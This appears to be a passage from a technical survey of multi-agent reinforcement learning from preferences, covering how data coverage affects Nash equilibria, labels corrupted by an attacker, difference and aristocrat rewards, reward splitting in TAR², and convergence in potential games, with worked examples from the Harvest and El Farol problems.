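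MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from labels for the whole team, but the set-up put those methods at a disadvantage. To imitate an overloaded human, the researchers gave the team a random label whenever the individual judges disagreed. Three independent judges, each equally likely to prefer either segment, would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs, so the other three quarters would get random labels. Judges with related criteria would disagree less often. But when they do disagree, someone has to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss, which is the purpose of a team judge.

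### Learning without a separate reward model

MARP and MAGPIE both turn labels into rewards and then rewards into policies, so mistakes in the rewards carry over into the policies. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, skip the separate reward model. Their method uses a fixed store of comparisons between whole-team trajectories to learn a Q-function, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. A Q-function implies a reward for every step:

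$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. If an action is worth 10 and the next state is worth 9.5, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the implied reward is about 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula can compare sums of these implied rewards, so the labels train the Q-function directly. The team's Q-function is a weighted sum of the agents' individual Q-functions. Each agent learns its policy by imitating the stored actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated value for the team.

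In the combat game StarCraft II, this worked better in most tasks than learning a reward first. With the same labels, O-MAPL won 93% of its battles in a task called corridor, compared with 49% for the two-stage method. In a task with two teams of five, O-MAPL won 54% and the two-stage method 49%. A simpler version that gave each agent's Q-function equal weight did about as well in both tasks, so the weighting explains little of the advantage there. Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled datasets exist for such tasks. They labelled trajectories by the quality of the dataset they came from, or had the language model GPT-4o compare descriptions of them. GPT-4o's labels led to higher win rates than the labels based on dataset quality in most tasks.

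*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also does without a reward model, and uses human judgments of only part of the group. Its agents form a network, like traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. Each agent makes a small random change to its policy, and people compare how its neighbourhood performs before and after the changes. The agent uses their preference to estimate which way to adjust its policy. If the neighbourhood reaches two junctions in each direction along a single road, the judge sees five junctions.

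No central trainer is necessary, and Dai and colleagues prove that the policies approach a point where further small changes bring almost no improvement, though this may be only a local optimum. Judges also miss any damage that happens outside the neighbourhood or after the comparison ends, as with short clips of Harvest.

### Why the data must show agents deviating alone

When the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, as in O-MAPL, the algorithm can't try out behaviour that is missing from it. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a dataset must contain for an algorithm to find a Nash equilibrium. Each comparison in the paper has one label per agent, recording which trajectory is better for that agent.

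With a single agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. A cautious algorithm can assume the worst about everything else and still find that policy. With several agents this fails, because whether a set of policies is an equilibrium depends on what would happen if one agent departed from it. Take the row player's payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose that the data never show this player defecting alone:

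| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | unseen | 1 |

Suppose also that the other player has no reason to leave mutual cooperation. Then mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the missing payoff is 1, but not if it is 3, because the row player would gain by defecting. No number of comparisons among the other three outcomes can show which case holds.

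Zhang and colleagues prove the general result with two games that each have two unseen outcomes. One player chooses top or bottom and wants a high number, while the other chooses left or right and wants a low one.

| Outcome | Game 1 | Game 2 | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| top, right | 1 | 0 | no |
| bottom, left | 0 | 1 | no |
| bottom, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

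The equilibrium is top-left in game 1 and bottom-right in game 2. The data include both outcomes, but they are worth the same, so in either game a comparison is equally likely to favour each one, and no algorithm can tell the two games apart. The Nash gap measures the resulting error as the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone to its best policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the algorithm's policies choose top, and $q$ the probability that they choose left. The Nash gap is $0.5(2-p-q)$ in game 1 and $0.5(p+q)$ in game 2. These add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games.

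What suffices is unilateral coverage, meaning that the data cover an equilibrium and also every case in which one agent deviates from it while the others don't. Zhang and colleagues write $U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)$ for how uncertain the dataset $\mathcal D$ leaves the rewards and state changes that policies $\pi$ would lead to. Leaving out constants and factors such as the length of the episode, they prove that an algorithm can find policies $\hat\pi$ with

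$$\text{Nash gap}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \max_{i,\,\pi_i}\ U_{\mathcal D}(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$$

where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium and $\pi_i$ is any policy to which agent $i$ might switch alone. The theorem assumes that rewards and state changes are linear functions of known features. For each candidate set of policies, the algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of what each agent could earn by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what it earns by staying. It then picks the set for which the differences add up to the least.

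Unilateral coverage requires much less data than covering every joint action. Five agents with Harvest's eight actions have $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible joint actions at a single step. If the equilibrium prescribes one action for each agent, the equilibrium and the joint actions in which one agent deviates from it make up only $1 + 5 \times 7 = 36$ of them. But the designer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, so deliberately collecting these 36 is hard. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Zhang and colleagues used a simpler one in their experiments.

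They trained agents on different mixes of data, with simulated labels. The clearest effect was in Overcooked, a game in which two agents have to work together in a kitchen:

| Data mix | Average return |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 |
| 3/4 experts, 1/4 random play | 35 |
| 1/2 experts, 1/4 one expert with a weaker partner, 1/4 random play | 222 |
| Equal parts of these three and two weaker agents together | 239 |

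Expert data alone did badly partly because comparisons between similar, good trajectories contain little information about what makes them good. Replacing a quarter of the data with games in which one expert had a weaker partner raised the result from 35 to 222. This fits the theory, but these games also added play of intermediate quality, which may also explain the improvement. The researchers didn't test a mix of experts, random play and pairs of weaker agents, which would have separated the two explanations. The other three tasks support the theory less. All four mixes did about equally well in one, adding random play was enough in another, and the share of expert data mattered more than variety in the third.

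MARP and MAGPIE are less exposed to this problem because their agents keep producing new behaviour for the judges to compare. If one agent starts to exploit the others, the consequences will appear in later episodes. But if agents that share a reward model behave alike, as Caftory and colleagues expect, MARP's buffer may contain many episodes in which all agents are greedy or all are restrained, and few in which one greedy agent exploits four restrained ones.

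### When some of the labels are wrong

Coverage also affects how much damage bad labels can do. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, analyse the case where an attacker may alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the stored comparisons in any way. This includes judges who are consistently wrong about some kind of behaviour, provided that it affects no more than that fraction. With $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, the bounds on the Nash gap grow roughly as follows, leaving out constants, episode length and optimisation error:

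| What the data cover | Bound on the Nash gap |
|---|---|
| All policies | $n\epsilon + n/\sqrt{m}$ |
| An equilibrium and lone deviations from it | $n\sqrt{\epsilon} + n/\sqrt{m}$ |

If 1% of the comparisons are corrupted, the first term is $0.01n$ with full coverage and $0.1n$ with unilateral coverage. To halve the term under unilateral coverage, the designer would have to cut corruption to 0.25%. Nika and colleagues say it is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid this penalty for weaker coverage.

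Both bounds double when the number of agents doubles, but the Nash gap is a sum over agents, so the bound on the average gain per agent stays the same. Computation is a bigger obstacle for large groups, since finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster algorithm for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions through a shared random signal and none gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. The faster algorithm's bound has an additional term proportional to $n^2/T$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of optimisation steps, so doubling the number of agents requires four times as many steps to keep this term the same. The agents also need the shared signal when they act, which makes them less independent than the agents in MARP.

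The bounds are far too loose to guarantee anything in a game as long as Harvest. Under unilateral coverage, the corruption term also contains a factor of $H^{5/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 1,000 steps, this factor is about 32 million, while the most an agent could gain grows only in proportion to $H$. With all other constants set to 1, the bound would be informative only if fewer than about one comparison in a billion were corrupted.

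## Dividing the collective score among the agents

Agents can share a reward function without sharing a payoff. Suppose that two agents harvest the same patch, each either restraining itself or taking all it can, and that one reward model predicts these rewards for them (the row agent's comes first):

| | Other restrains | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Take** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

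If the designer likes mutual restraint best and mutual taking least, this model ranks the group's outcomes correctly. Its predictions add up to 6 when both agents restrain, 5 when one takes and 2 when both take. But an agent that receives only its own prediction always does better by taking, since it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other restrains and 1 rather than 0 if the other takes. Both agents therefore take, and the group's total is 2. If each agent receives the sum instead, restraining earns it 6 rather than 5 if the other restrains and 5 rather than 2 if the other takes, so both restrain.

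With own-share rewards, this is a social dilemma. With a common payoff the dilemma disappears, although the reward model is the same.

More labels comparing whole outcomes would not fix the division. A second model could differ only in the mixed outcome, giving the taker 2 and the restrained agent 3. The sum is still 5, so the model's predictions about which outcome wins stay the same. But each agent now does better by restraining, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other restrains and 3 rather than 1 if the other takes. The two models fit every comparison of whole outcomes equally well, but the first leads the group to a total of 2 and the second to 6.

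### Own-share rewards in MARP

In MARP, each policy maximises only its own share of the score, which is the reward that the shared model predicts for that agent. In Joint-Episode training, the labels constrain only the sum of these rewards over all agents. If efficiency is the collective measure, a model that predicts one point for an agent whenever it eats an apple, and nothing otherwise, would therefore fit every label, because its predictions sum to the group's harvest. But each agent would then be maximising the game's original reward, and PPO agents trained on that reward stripped the orchard. This possibility is inferred from the method's equations, and Caftory and colleagues don't report it, though they don't claim that the model's division of the score is unique.

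Since the Joint-Episode agents did preserve the orchard, their learned rewards must have differed from one point per apple in a way that affected their behaviour. The lower prediction for lone apples may be that difference. Suppose, as a rough example, that when an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the group loses four later apples, which five agents would have shared equally. At one point per apple, the agent gains 1 now and loses 0.8 later, so it eats the apple, and the group loses 3 on balance. The agent would leave the apple if the model predicted a reward below 0.8 for eating it. But if another agent is sure to eat the apple anyway, leaving it doesn't preserve the later apples. The agent will then hold back only if the model predicts a lower reward for eating the apple than for walking past.

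More generally, when agent $i$ alone changes its behaviour, the predicted group score changes by

$$\Delta G = \Delta r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta r_j$$

An own-share reward is safe if, whenever $\Delta r_i$ is positive, the others together lose less than agent $i$ gains. In the opening example, a taker gains 2 and makes the other agent lose 3, so the condition fails. Agents in separate orchards meet it automatically. In a shared orchard, the model has to subtract later harm from an agent's reward at the moment the agent causes it. MAGPIE's error bound assumes that the condition holds.

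In Local-Trajectory training, every agent's trajectory gets the label of the whole episode. One point per apple no longer fits these labels well, because a greedy agent may have the largest harvest in a losing episode. The best-fitting total for a trajectory estimates how well the group did, based on what one agent saw and did. If the agent's window shows enough to estimate this well, its reward is close to a common payoff, which may be why these agents did as well as the others. But the model can also reward signs of success that the agent did not cause. If healthy patches are more common in winning episodes, an agent might earn reward just by standing next to one.

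This too is an inference, and the one relevant test doesn't support it. If the model rewarded the sight of apples, its predictions should be higher for eating an apple with at least four others in the window than for eating the only one in view. The predictions for the two cases did not differ significantly. The model may still have relied on other signs, such as how crowded the area was.

### Two requirements for a good reward

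In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to turn a score for the whole system into a reward for each agent. Each agent must have a realistic chance of learning to increase its reward, and the system must do well when all the agents succeed. Tumer and Wolpert later defined both requirements exactly in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*.

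The first is alignment, which they call being factored. Hold the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed and rank agent $i$'s options, once by its own reward $g_i$ and once by the group's score $G$. The reward is aligned if the two rankings always agree:

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) > G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

If all rewards are aligned, no agent at a Nash equilibrium can raise the group's score by acting alone. A coordinated change by several agents might still raise it. The price of anarchy measures how far the group's score at the worst equilibrium falls below the best possible score.

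Wolpert and colleagues warn against a weaker condition that looks just as good, under which any change that raises every agent's reward also raises the group's score. This condition always holds when each agent's reward is its own share of the score, because the shares add up to the score. It therefore holds in the opening example, yet the group still ends with a score of 2.

The second requirement is that an agent can detect its own effect on its reward. Tumer and Wolpert call this learnability and measure it as a signal-to-noise ratio. In simplified form, for two actions $a$ and $a'$,

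$$\Lambda = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of } g_i \text{ when agent } i\text{'s action is fixed}}}$$

The numerator measures how much the agent's choice changes the reward. The denominator measures how much the reward varies for other reasons, mainly because the other agents keep changing what they do.

A common payoff is aligned by definition, since $g_i = G$, but its learnability gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each agent's contribution to the score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a better action by one agent adds 1. The other agents then add noise with a standard deviation of 2 in a group of 5, and 10 in a group of 101. The number of trials needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the noise, so an agent in the larger group needs about 25 times as many.

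Own-share rewards often leave out most of this noise but may not be aligned. Tumer and Wolpert note that, in general, rewards can't be both aligned and completely free of noise for every agent. The practical aim is therefore to remove as much noise as possible without losing alignment.

### The difference reward and the aristocrat utility

Start with the common payoff and subtract a quantity $D$ that may depend on what the other agents do, but not on what agent $i$ does:

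$$g_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - D(a_{-i})$$

When agent $i$ compares two of its actions, $D$ is the same for both and cancels. The reward is therefore aligned for any $D$, so the designer can choose the $D$ that removes the most noise.

One choice is the score that the group would have had if agent $i$ had taken some fixed default action $c_i$. This gives the difference reward:

$$g_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

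Another agent's good luck doesn't affect agent $i$'s reward if it raises both terms by the same amount. Wolpert and colleagues called this reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had made no difference.

$D$ can also be the average score over the actions that agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. For any given behaviour of the other agents, subtracting this average leaves the smallest squared remainder, so under mild approximations this choice gives the highest learnability. Tumer and Wolpert named the result the aristocrat utility. Its drawback is that it requires calculating the average.

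In the opening example, the default action is to take, and the aristocrat utility assumes the agent is equally likely to restrain or take.

| Reward | If the other restrains: restrain / take | If the other takes: restrain / take |
|---|---|---|
| Own share | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| Common payoff | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 |
| Difference reward | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Aristocrat utility | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1.5 / −1.5 |

In the last three rows, an agent's reward is 1 higher for restraining than for taking if the other agent restrains, and 3 higher if the other takes. The rows differ only in the part of the reward that the agent can't control.

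The gain from removing this part can be large. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents with a common payoff. The result was within one bin of the best in 72% of the runs with the difference reward and in none of the runs with the common payoff.

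Tumer and Wolpert ran a similar test with 100 agents, each of which decided whether to include its own faulty sensor in an average. Agents with the aristocrat utility came closest to cancelling out the sensors' errors. Agents with a common payoff struggled to learn and did worse than a simple search that changed the selection at random and kept the changes that improved the result. The aristocrat utility's lead over this search grew with the size of the group, up to a factor of twenty for 1,000 sensors.

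The default action affects how much noise is left in each agent's reward, but not alignment. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's second problem, people choose music formats, and each is happier when neighbours choose the same ones. A default of choosing every format worked far better than a default of choosing none. Choosing none as the default is close to the Groves payments of economics, which charge people for their effect on others. But Groves payments also have to make people report their preferences honestly, which Wolpert and Tumer point out is unnecessary when a designer writes the agents' rewards.

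### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a score in a variant of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ guests is worth

$$x\,e^{-x/6}$$

to the group. This value rises until there are 6 guests and then falls as the bar gets crowded. In one version of the experiment all seven nights count equally, and in another only a single night counts, with a weight of 7. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night and tends to choose nights with high estimates.

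The agents receive one of three rewards:

- Equal division splits a night's value among the guests who came that night, so each gets $e^{-x/6}$.
- A common payoff gives every agent the value of the whole week.
- The difference reward gives each agent the value of its night minus the value that the night would have had without it.

Under equal division, an agent that becomes the seventh guest on a night that counts receives $e^{-7/6}$, or about 0.31, so it has a reason to attend if the other nights are more crowded. But its arrival lowers the value of the night from 2.21 to 2.18. The difference reward is about −0.03, which correctly reflects that the group would be better off if the agent stayed away.

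There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold. The best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a collective score of about 13.2. Equal division gives each agent a larger reward on emptier nights, so it pushes agents towards an even spread of 24 per night, which scores only 3.1.

The difference reward breaks up this even spread. With 24 agents on every night, an agent lowers the value of its own night by 0.058, but would lower the value of another night by only 0.052 if it moved there, so it moves. Each further agent does less harm as a night fills, so agents keep moving until one night holds the surplus. The reward is aligned only with the total, so a designer who also cares how the 132 agents fare has to include that in the score.

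Over 50 runs, agents with the difference reward reached the best possible total in both versions. Agents with the common payoff also reached it, but took 1,250 weeks when one night counted (more than 4 times as long) and 6,500 weeks when all seven did (more than 30 times as long). Under equal division, the total was poor and got worse as the agents learned. When only one night counts, the other nights give no reward, so any positive reward draws the agents to that night, and the crowding lowers the total.

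The difference reward also requires less information than the common payoff here, because an agent only has to know how many guests came on its own night rather than on all seven nights.

### When actions have later effects

In the bar problem, the agents influence each other only through their rewards. Wolpert and colleagues also built a case in which the difference reward fails because one agent's choice determines what others do. Each "leader" has two "followers", who must go on the same night as the leader. The difference reward replaces the leader's action with a default but leaves the followers' actions unchanged.

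Difference rewards can fail when some agents follow another. Suppose a leader and two followers together earn 1 if they go out on Monday and 10 if they go out on Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is the group's score minus the score the formula gives the two followers alone. If the formula gives the followers 0 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, the leader's reward is $1 - 0 = 1$ for Monday and $10 - 12 = -2$ for Tuesday. The leader therefore chooses Monday, and the group earns 1 instead of 10. This happens because the formula assumes the followers could go out on Tuesday without the leader, which they would never do.

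In the worst case the researchers constructed, performance started poor and got worse. They fixed this by having the program look for agents with correlated choices, put them into groups of three, and give each group a single difference reward. After the regrouping at week 500, performance quickly rose to the optimum.

Harvest has the same problem, because eating an apple affects what everyone can harvest later. The group's score for one step is the number of apples eaten in that step. As long as no two agents go for the same apple, replacing an agent's action with standing still lowers this score by one if the agent was eating an apple, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A difference reward calculated one step at a time therefore gives each agent one point per apple it eats, which is the selfish reward that leads agents to destroy the orchard. To include the later effects, the designer would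 have to estimate how the rest of the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

### Learning the difference reward

To calculate a difference reward, a designer must know what the score would have been if the agent had acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proposed two algorithms that use difference rewards. Both build on REINFORCE, an older method that makes each action more probable in proportion to the total reward that followed it. One of them, Dr.Reinforce, applies when the team's reward function is known. It replaces the team reward at each step with the aristocrat utility.

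Dr.ReinforceR is for cases where the reward function is unknown. It trains a network $R_\psi$ to predict the team reward from the state $s$ and everyone's actions, and pays agent $i$

$$r_t - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s_t)\, R_\psi(s_t, b, a^{-i}_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the actual team reward and $b$ runs over the actions that agent $i$ could have taken. With five possible actions, this takes five evaluations of the network for each agent at each step. Training is therefore central, while action stays decentralised.

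The main competitor was COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), which applies the same idea to a Q-function. A Q-function is harder to learn than a reward network because its training targets depend partly on its own changing estimates, while the reward network learns from observed rewards.

Castellini and colleagues tested the algorithms on a 10 × 10 grid with teams of three or more agents. In the first task, the agents had to spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks. Dr.Reinforce, which used the exact reward function, always found good policies. Dr.ReinforceR matched the exact version with three agents and did worse than it with more, but still beat COMA and the other algorithms tested. In the second task, the team had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR came close to the exact version at every team size, while COMA did worse than plain independent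 learners with five or eight agents.

The network's errors help explain the gap in the first task. When the researchers tested it on random states and actions, its errors grew with team size in the landmark task but stayed low in the other task. An aristocrat utility depends on accurate predictions in such cases, because calculating it requires estimating what would have happened if one agent had done something unusual while the rest behaved as they did. Data for learning a Nash equilibrium must cover the same cases. Symmetric random errors did little harm because they tended to cancel out. Setting some rewards to zero did more damage, especially in the landmark task.

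### A gap in the first proof

Castellini and colleagues also claim to prove that Dr.Reinforce changes the policies in the same direction, on average, as REINFORCE with a common payoff, and therefore converges to a local optimum for the team. Their argument uses a standard fact about baselines, the quantities an algorithm subtracts from the total reward to reduce noise. If the action at time $t$ doesn't influence the baseline, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the baseline's effects on them cancel out.

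The quantity that Dr.Reinforce subtracts is

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s_{t+l})\, R(s_{t+l}, b, a^{-i}_{t+l})$$

The first term, with $l = 0$, meets the condition. The later terms contain the states $s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}$ and so on, which the action at time $t$ may well have changed. The step in the proof that treats the entire sum as unaffected by the action is therefore invalid.

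In a two-step example of what can go wrong, an agent can either eat the last apple in a patch for a team reward of 1, or leave it, in which case its partner harvests 3 apples in the next step. The agent's own action in the second step has no effect. There is no discounting, and the agent is equally likely to eat or leave the apple.

| | Eat | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 1 | 3 |
| Dr.Reinforce, first step | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
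| Dr.Reinforce, second step | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Dr.Reinforce, total | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| COMA | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Dr.Reinforce makes eating more probable, even though eating lowers the team's total by 2 points. The calculation leaves out the partner's 3 apples because they don't depend on the agent's second action, although they do depend on its first. COMA subtracts only an average over the agent's current actions and keeps the long-term consequences in its Q-function, so its update goes in the right direction if the Q-function is accurate. Subtracting only the first term from the team's total would also repair Dr.Reinforce's proof.

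The experiments probably didn't expose this gap because moving towards an uncovered landmark or keeping the prey in sight usually helps the team both immediately and later. The gap would matter much more in a social dilemma like Harvest, where actions that bring immediate reward cause harm later.

### Spreading one score over agents and steps

Dr.ReinforceR requires a team reward at every step, but equality and sustainability are known only at the end of an episode. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide a single final score over both agents and time steps. If $R(\tau)$ is the score of episode $\tau$, agent $i$ receives at step $t$

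$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_{t}\; R(\tau)$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the agents' shares over all steps add up to exactly the collective score. If the score is 20, an agent with a weight of 0.4 at a step with a weight of 0.1 receives 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8 for that step.

A network calculates the weights from the agents' observations and actions. Its attention layers relate different steps and agents to each other, and it also receives information about how the episode ended. During training it learns to make its predicted rewards add up to the actual score. It is also trained to infer each agent's action from successive observations, which helps it keep track of who did what. Like MARP, it turns a score for a whole episode into a reward for each step, but it learns from the score instead of comparisons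 and can use information about the whole group.

Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² in three football tasks and three combat tasks, in which agents received no reward until the end of the episode. TAR² learned faster and reached higher returns than four other ways of dividing the score. The simplest, which gave every agent an equal share at every step, stopped improving early. In football, TAR² matched or outperformed rewards that the game gave at every step. Learning got worse when the researchers removed the information about the episode's ending, the task of identifying actions, or the rule that the shares must add up to the score.

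### Does the division preserve the optimum?

Kapoor and colleagues claim that their division leaves the best policies unchanged, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. This is an established way of adding rewards to speed up learning. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

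Without discounting, these payments add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is always zero, no behaviour can change the total, so the best policy stays the best. Kapoor and colleagues cite an extension of this result to several agents, in which the Nash equilibria stay the same. That includes the bad equilibria, so shaping of this kind can't remove a social dilemma.

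To fit TAR² into this form, they define the potential of a state as

$$\Phi_i(s_t) = R(\tau) \sum_{t' \le t} w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'}\, w^{\text{time}}_{t'}$$

This is the running total of what agent $i$ has received. It contains the final score, which depends on actions nobody has taken yet, so it isn't a function of the current state. At the end of the episode it equals the agent's total reward, which depends on how the agent behaved. If running totals counted as potentials, every reward, including one point per apple, would be harmless shaping.

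The paper's second argument is that dividing the final score makes each agent's updates smaller without changing their direction. Let $\delta_i(\tau)$ be the fraction of the final score $R(\tau)$ that agent $i$ receives over the whole episode, so that its total payment is $\delta_i(\tau)\,R(\tau)$. The proof treats $\delta_i$ as a positive constant. But this fraction depends on the agent's own actions, so an agent can also earn more by increasing it.

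In the opening example, each agent receives half of 6 when both restrain, and an agent that takes from a restrained partner receives all of 5. These fractions are never negative and always add up to 1, so they meet TAR²'s requirements, yet they lead both agents to take. Kapoor and colleagues' theorem adds each agent's share to the original team reward, while their training procedure gives agents only their shares. Adding the team reward would not sustain mutual restraint, since an agent with a restrained partner would then receive $6 + 3 = 9$ for restraining and $5 + 5 = 10$ for taking.

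Fixed fractions would preserve the optimum. If each of five agents always receives a fifth of the score, its reward is a smaller version of the common payoff. But the agent learns little about its own effect, as with the equal rewards, under which training stopped improving early. The weights that make TAR² informative can also make it misaligned. This may rarely matter in football and combat, because an agent usually gets more credit by helping its team to win. Kapoor and colleagues note that rewarding agents for their individual contributions can make them greedy when a task requires teamwork.

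For MARP, the simplest fix would be to give each agent the sum of all five predicted rewards. The model already calculates these predictions, and the policies could still train separately and act on their own observations. A one-step difference reward would not help, because each prediction depends on only one agent's observation and action. Changing an agent's action changes only its own term in the sum, so the difference reward would equal that agent's own predicted reward, apart from a term it can't influence. With five agents, the extra noise from a shared reward should be tolerable, and rewarding agents with the group's total already worked well in the SocialJax version of Harvest. Caftory and colleagues could test the change by rerunning their Joint-Episode experiments and altering only how the predicted rewards are assigned to agents.

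## What separate learners converge to

If each MARP agent received the sum of all five predicted rewards, and the predictions were correct, every agent would have an aligned reward and none could gain by harming the group. But the agents would still learn separately, each adjusting its policy while the others adjust theirs, and they could settle on joint behaviour much worse than the best available.

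### Potential games

Most of what theorists can prove about separate learners concerns potential games. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$, the potential, tracks every agent's incentive to change its behaviour. If agent $i$ switches from action $a_i'$ to $a_i$ while the others stay as they are, its reward changes by exactly as much as the potential:

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i', a_{-i})$$

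When every agent receives the group's score $G$ as its reward, the game is a potential game with $G$ as the potential. The same is true when each agent receives the difference reward, because the amount it subtracts from $G$ stays the same when only that agent changes its action, and so cancels.

If agents take turns switching to better actions, each switch raises the potential. With finitely many actions the switching must stop, so the agents end up at a Nash equilibrium. But the potential may have nothing to do with what the designer wants. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game, because defecting always earns a player one extra point. Its potential is the number of defectors, which is highest when both players defect.

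*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to games whose state changes over time. In a Markov potential game, the same equality holds for each agent's expected discounted return, for any starting state and any policy the agent switches to. A reward that all agents share at every step guarantees this, but it is harder to achieve with other rewards. The paper constructs games that are potential games in each state taken alone but not as a whole, because actions also affect which state comes next. Actions in Harvest also affect the next state, so Harvest with own-share rewards may not be a Markov potential game.

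### What the convergence theorems prove

The simplest learning rule in these theorems is independent policy gradient. All agents simultaneously work out how small changes to their own policies would affect their own returns, and each moves in the direction that raises its return. In a Markov potential game, changing agent $i$'s policy affects its return and the potential equally, so the agents' separate steps add up to one gradient ascent step on $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues prove that this process reaches an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

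Their bounds grow with the number of states, which is very large in most games. An orchard with 50 apple sites has over $10^{15}$ combinations of full and empty sites. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the explicit dependence on the number of states and also covered agents that estimate values from features of the state. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved a faster rate for agents that can evaluate their policies exactly, as long as each agent's best action stays clearly better than its second best.

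The most recent result, in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), comes close to how agents would learn in the field. Each agent learns from one observed cost per time step, and the game is never reset. The paper bounds the largest gain any agent could make by changing its policy alone, averaged over all of training.

| Result | Work needed for a gap of $\epsilon$ | Extra work to halve the gap |
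|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, exact evaluation | $1/\epsilon$ | 2 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Ding and colleagues, samples and features | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues, samples | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times |
| Etesami, policies held fixed while sampling | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| Etesami, one continuous run | $1/\epsilon^{7.5}$ | 181 times |

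The units of work and the assumptions differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the algorithms. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) reports that Mao and colleagues reduced the sample-based bound to $1/\epsilon^{4.5}$ in 2022.

The table also omits constants, which can be large. Sun and colleagues' bound is proportional to $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that any agent ever gives to the actions that are currently best for it. Take a one-step game with four agents, a potential between 0 and 1, and best actions that beat the alternatives by at least 0.1. The bound then guarantees an average gap of 0.01 after about 27,000 iterations if $c$ is 0.3, but only after about 800,000 if $c$ is 0.01. The bound is larger when $c$ is small because an agent that has almost stopped trying what is now its best action gets very little signal to return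 to it.

Etesami's bound also includes errors that more training doesn't remove. They depend on how far the game is from an exact potential game, how biased the agents' estimates are, and how much one agent's action affects the next state. That effect would be large in Harvest, where every move changes the state.

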